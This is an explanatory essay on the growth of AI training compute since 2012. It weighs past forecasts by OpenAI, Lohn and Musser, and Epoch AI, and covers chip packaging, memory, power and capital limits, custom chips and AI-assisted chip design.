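In 2018, OpenAI found that training compute had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled only every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, so better chips alone could have explained most of the earlier growth. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so budgets had plenty of room to grow. OpenAI thought the trend might last several more years and cautioned against being confident that it would stop soon.

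The trend ended almost immediately. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. If compute had grown tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, the largest model in OpenAI's analysis, a run would have reached nearly 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025, more than 10,000 times Grok 4's total. Part of the error arose because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. The main reason, though, was that moving from a few chips to hundreds is cheap and quick, while each later step costs far more.

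In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that, at Google's cloud prices for TPU v3, a model on OpenAI's trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. Even rapid progress in chips could not sustain the trend, because it depended mainly on higher spending. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date at which the cost passed GDP would move only to May 2027.

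Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and might already have done so. They were less successful in predicting that progress would then depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute. Compute has kept growing for years, at about half the earlier rate. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had five years earlier, an increase of 4.4-fold a year.

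Lohn and Musser also underestimated chip progress by relying on 32-bit performance. At the cloud prices they cite, Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more 32-bit computation per dollar than the V100. With the Tensor Cores and 16-bit numbers that developers used for training, it offered 2.1 times as much. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that shorter number formats had made training two to three times as fast but expected those gains to run out soon, whereas Nvidia has since moved to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

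Lohn and Musser overestimated the supply of chips. They assumed that about 28 million Nvidia GPUs entered data centres each year, though they warned that this might be well above the number suitable for training. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold fewer than 800,000 of its leading AI chips in 2022. Even with the higher figure, *AI and Compute* calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on OpenAI's trend would need every data-centre GPU for three years. But supply also grew much faster than Lohn and Musser expected once demand rose.

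Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 has held up better so far. It concluded that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year and that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The table shows when the largest run would reach this size at different constant growth rates.

| Growth per year | Basis | Date of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run |
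|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Trend since 2020 | Spring 2029 |
| 4 times | Epoch AI's 2024 study | Late 2029 |
| 3.3 times | Growth of the largest site, with no longer runs | Mid-2030 |
| 2.5 times | Growth of new chip capacity | Early 2032 |

If the fivefold growth continues until January 2028 and then slows to 2.5-fold, the forecast date is early 2030. So the forecast can still hold after a substantial slowdown, if the slowdown comes late enough. But the evidence for the current trend is weaker than these dates make it seem, because developers have disclosed little about their largest training runs since early 2025.

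### Power, memory, packaging and money

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 26 million H100-equivalents for nine months, seven times Hyperion's planned capacity. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and about 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, the run would need 41 gigawatts. Better chips would reduce this to about 11 gigawatts if performance per watt improves 1.4-fold a year for four years, but that demand would probably still have to be spread over several sites.

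Memory and packaging are tighter limits on the number of chips. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS to join the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, CoWoS and HBM limited the production of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of processor dies did not. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide supply, with midpoints for packaging.

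| Component | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at the end of the year (wafers per month) | 37,500 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM sales (billion dollars) | 18 | 35 | – |
| 3- to 5-nanometre processor wafers (millions) | 2.5 | 3.8 | – |

The supply of processor wafers grew the least, by about 50% in 2025, but AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers for a larger share of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging already go mainly to AI chips, so AI companies depend on new factories to get more of them.

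Average packaging capacity over the year will grow about 1.6-fold in 2026, down from 2.1-fold in 2025. For new computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would have to carry about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before. That is slightly faster than chips are improving per dollar. Unless TSMC expands faster, the supply of new computing capacity will depend increasingly on better chips.

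Developers also have to commit money earlier as projects grow. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 how long different investments take to produce usable compute:

| Main task | Investment | Time needed (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
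| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Investors usually want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI therefore expects each tenfold increase in a developer's compute to lengthen that wait by about a year. If the trend at the time of the forecast had continued, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays push the date to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers moved compute to them from other uses.

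So far, spending has grown faster than this forecast assumed. It started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but by November 2026 OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Some projects have also been much quicker than the table suggests. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus site in 122 days. The forecast could still hold, because the longest delays apply to new chip factories, which developers have only begun to need.

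Money becomes the main limit once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute. To keep increasing their compute fourfold a year, they would then need the supply of new chips to grow fourfold too. With performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, total spending would have to rise 2.7-fold. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI expects capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. At 2.7-fold growth, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world's current economic output. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

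Better chips set a minimum for these forecasts, because they would keep training compute growing even if developers' budgets stopped rising. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw computing power of frontier training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and predicts that growth will be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth falls to about 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate at which performance per dollar improves.

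These forecasts differ mainly over when spending will slow. Epoch AI has more recently re-examined the possible bottlenecks and concluded that each can probably be overcome. Growth could still slow, because the trend requires a 625-fold increase in four years, and a bottleneck that takes that long to overcome would delay it.

### What custom chips change

Google's and Amazon's chips give buyers more computation per dollar than Nvidia's, largely because buyers avoid Nvidia's profit margin. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought 2.5 times as much peak computation on Google's Trillium as on Nvidia's GB300, and 1.9 times as much on Amazon's Trainium2.

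A lower margin raises the level of compute but not its rate of growth. If a developer halved its cost per operation by switching to custom chips, it could double its training compute once. On the fivefold trend, compute doubles every 5.2 months, so the switch would put the developer about five months ahead. To gain more from margins, it would have to find an even cheaper supplier.

Even this gain depends on chip supply. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all use processor wafers from TSMC, the same packaging process, and HBM from the same few memory makers. When those suppliers are at full capacity, a TPU takes up packaging and memory that could have gone into a GPU, so the buyer saves money without adding many chips to the world's supply.

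Designers can get more computation from the scarce parts by using less of them per operation. Trillium has about 0.47 H100-equivalents per stack of HBM, compared with 0.2 for the first H100s. The same supply of HBM therefore provides more than twice as much peak computation in Trillium, though the gain is smaller for work limited by memory.

A second designer also reduces the risk that one company's mistake holds up the whole industry. If Nvidia had to delay a generation, Google and Amazon could use some of the packaging and memory Nvidia left free. Both are now large enough for this to matter. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). That is about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output in Epoch AI's forecast for the year. But a fault at TSMC or a shortage of HBM would affect all of them.

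In the longer run, custom chips could increase supply by making more money available for factories. Google and Amazon can offer TSMC and the memory makers higher prices or firm long-term orders and still pay less than they would for Nvidia's chips. But new factories take years to build, so orders placed in late 2026 would add little capacity before the end of the decade.

### AI-assisted chip design

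AI could speed up chip progress by shortening the design stage, which takes a year or longer and occupies thousands of engineers at the largest companies. In an early example, Amazon used AI agents to make one Trainium4 circuit 30% more efficient, though this improves the whole chip by much less. Performance per dollar currently grows 1.49-fold a year, so if AI brought a new chip to market six months early, buyers would get about 22% more computation per dollar during those months. If every generation took half as long and brought the same improvement, performance per dollar would rise 2.2-fold a year. Faster design alone is unlikely to achieve this, because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing. It also would not shorten the four to five years needed for a new chip factory. AI-assisted design would therefore help most if it produced chips that did more with the same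 wafers, memory and power.
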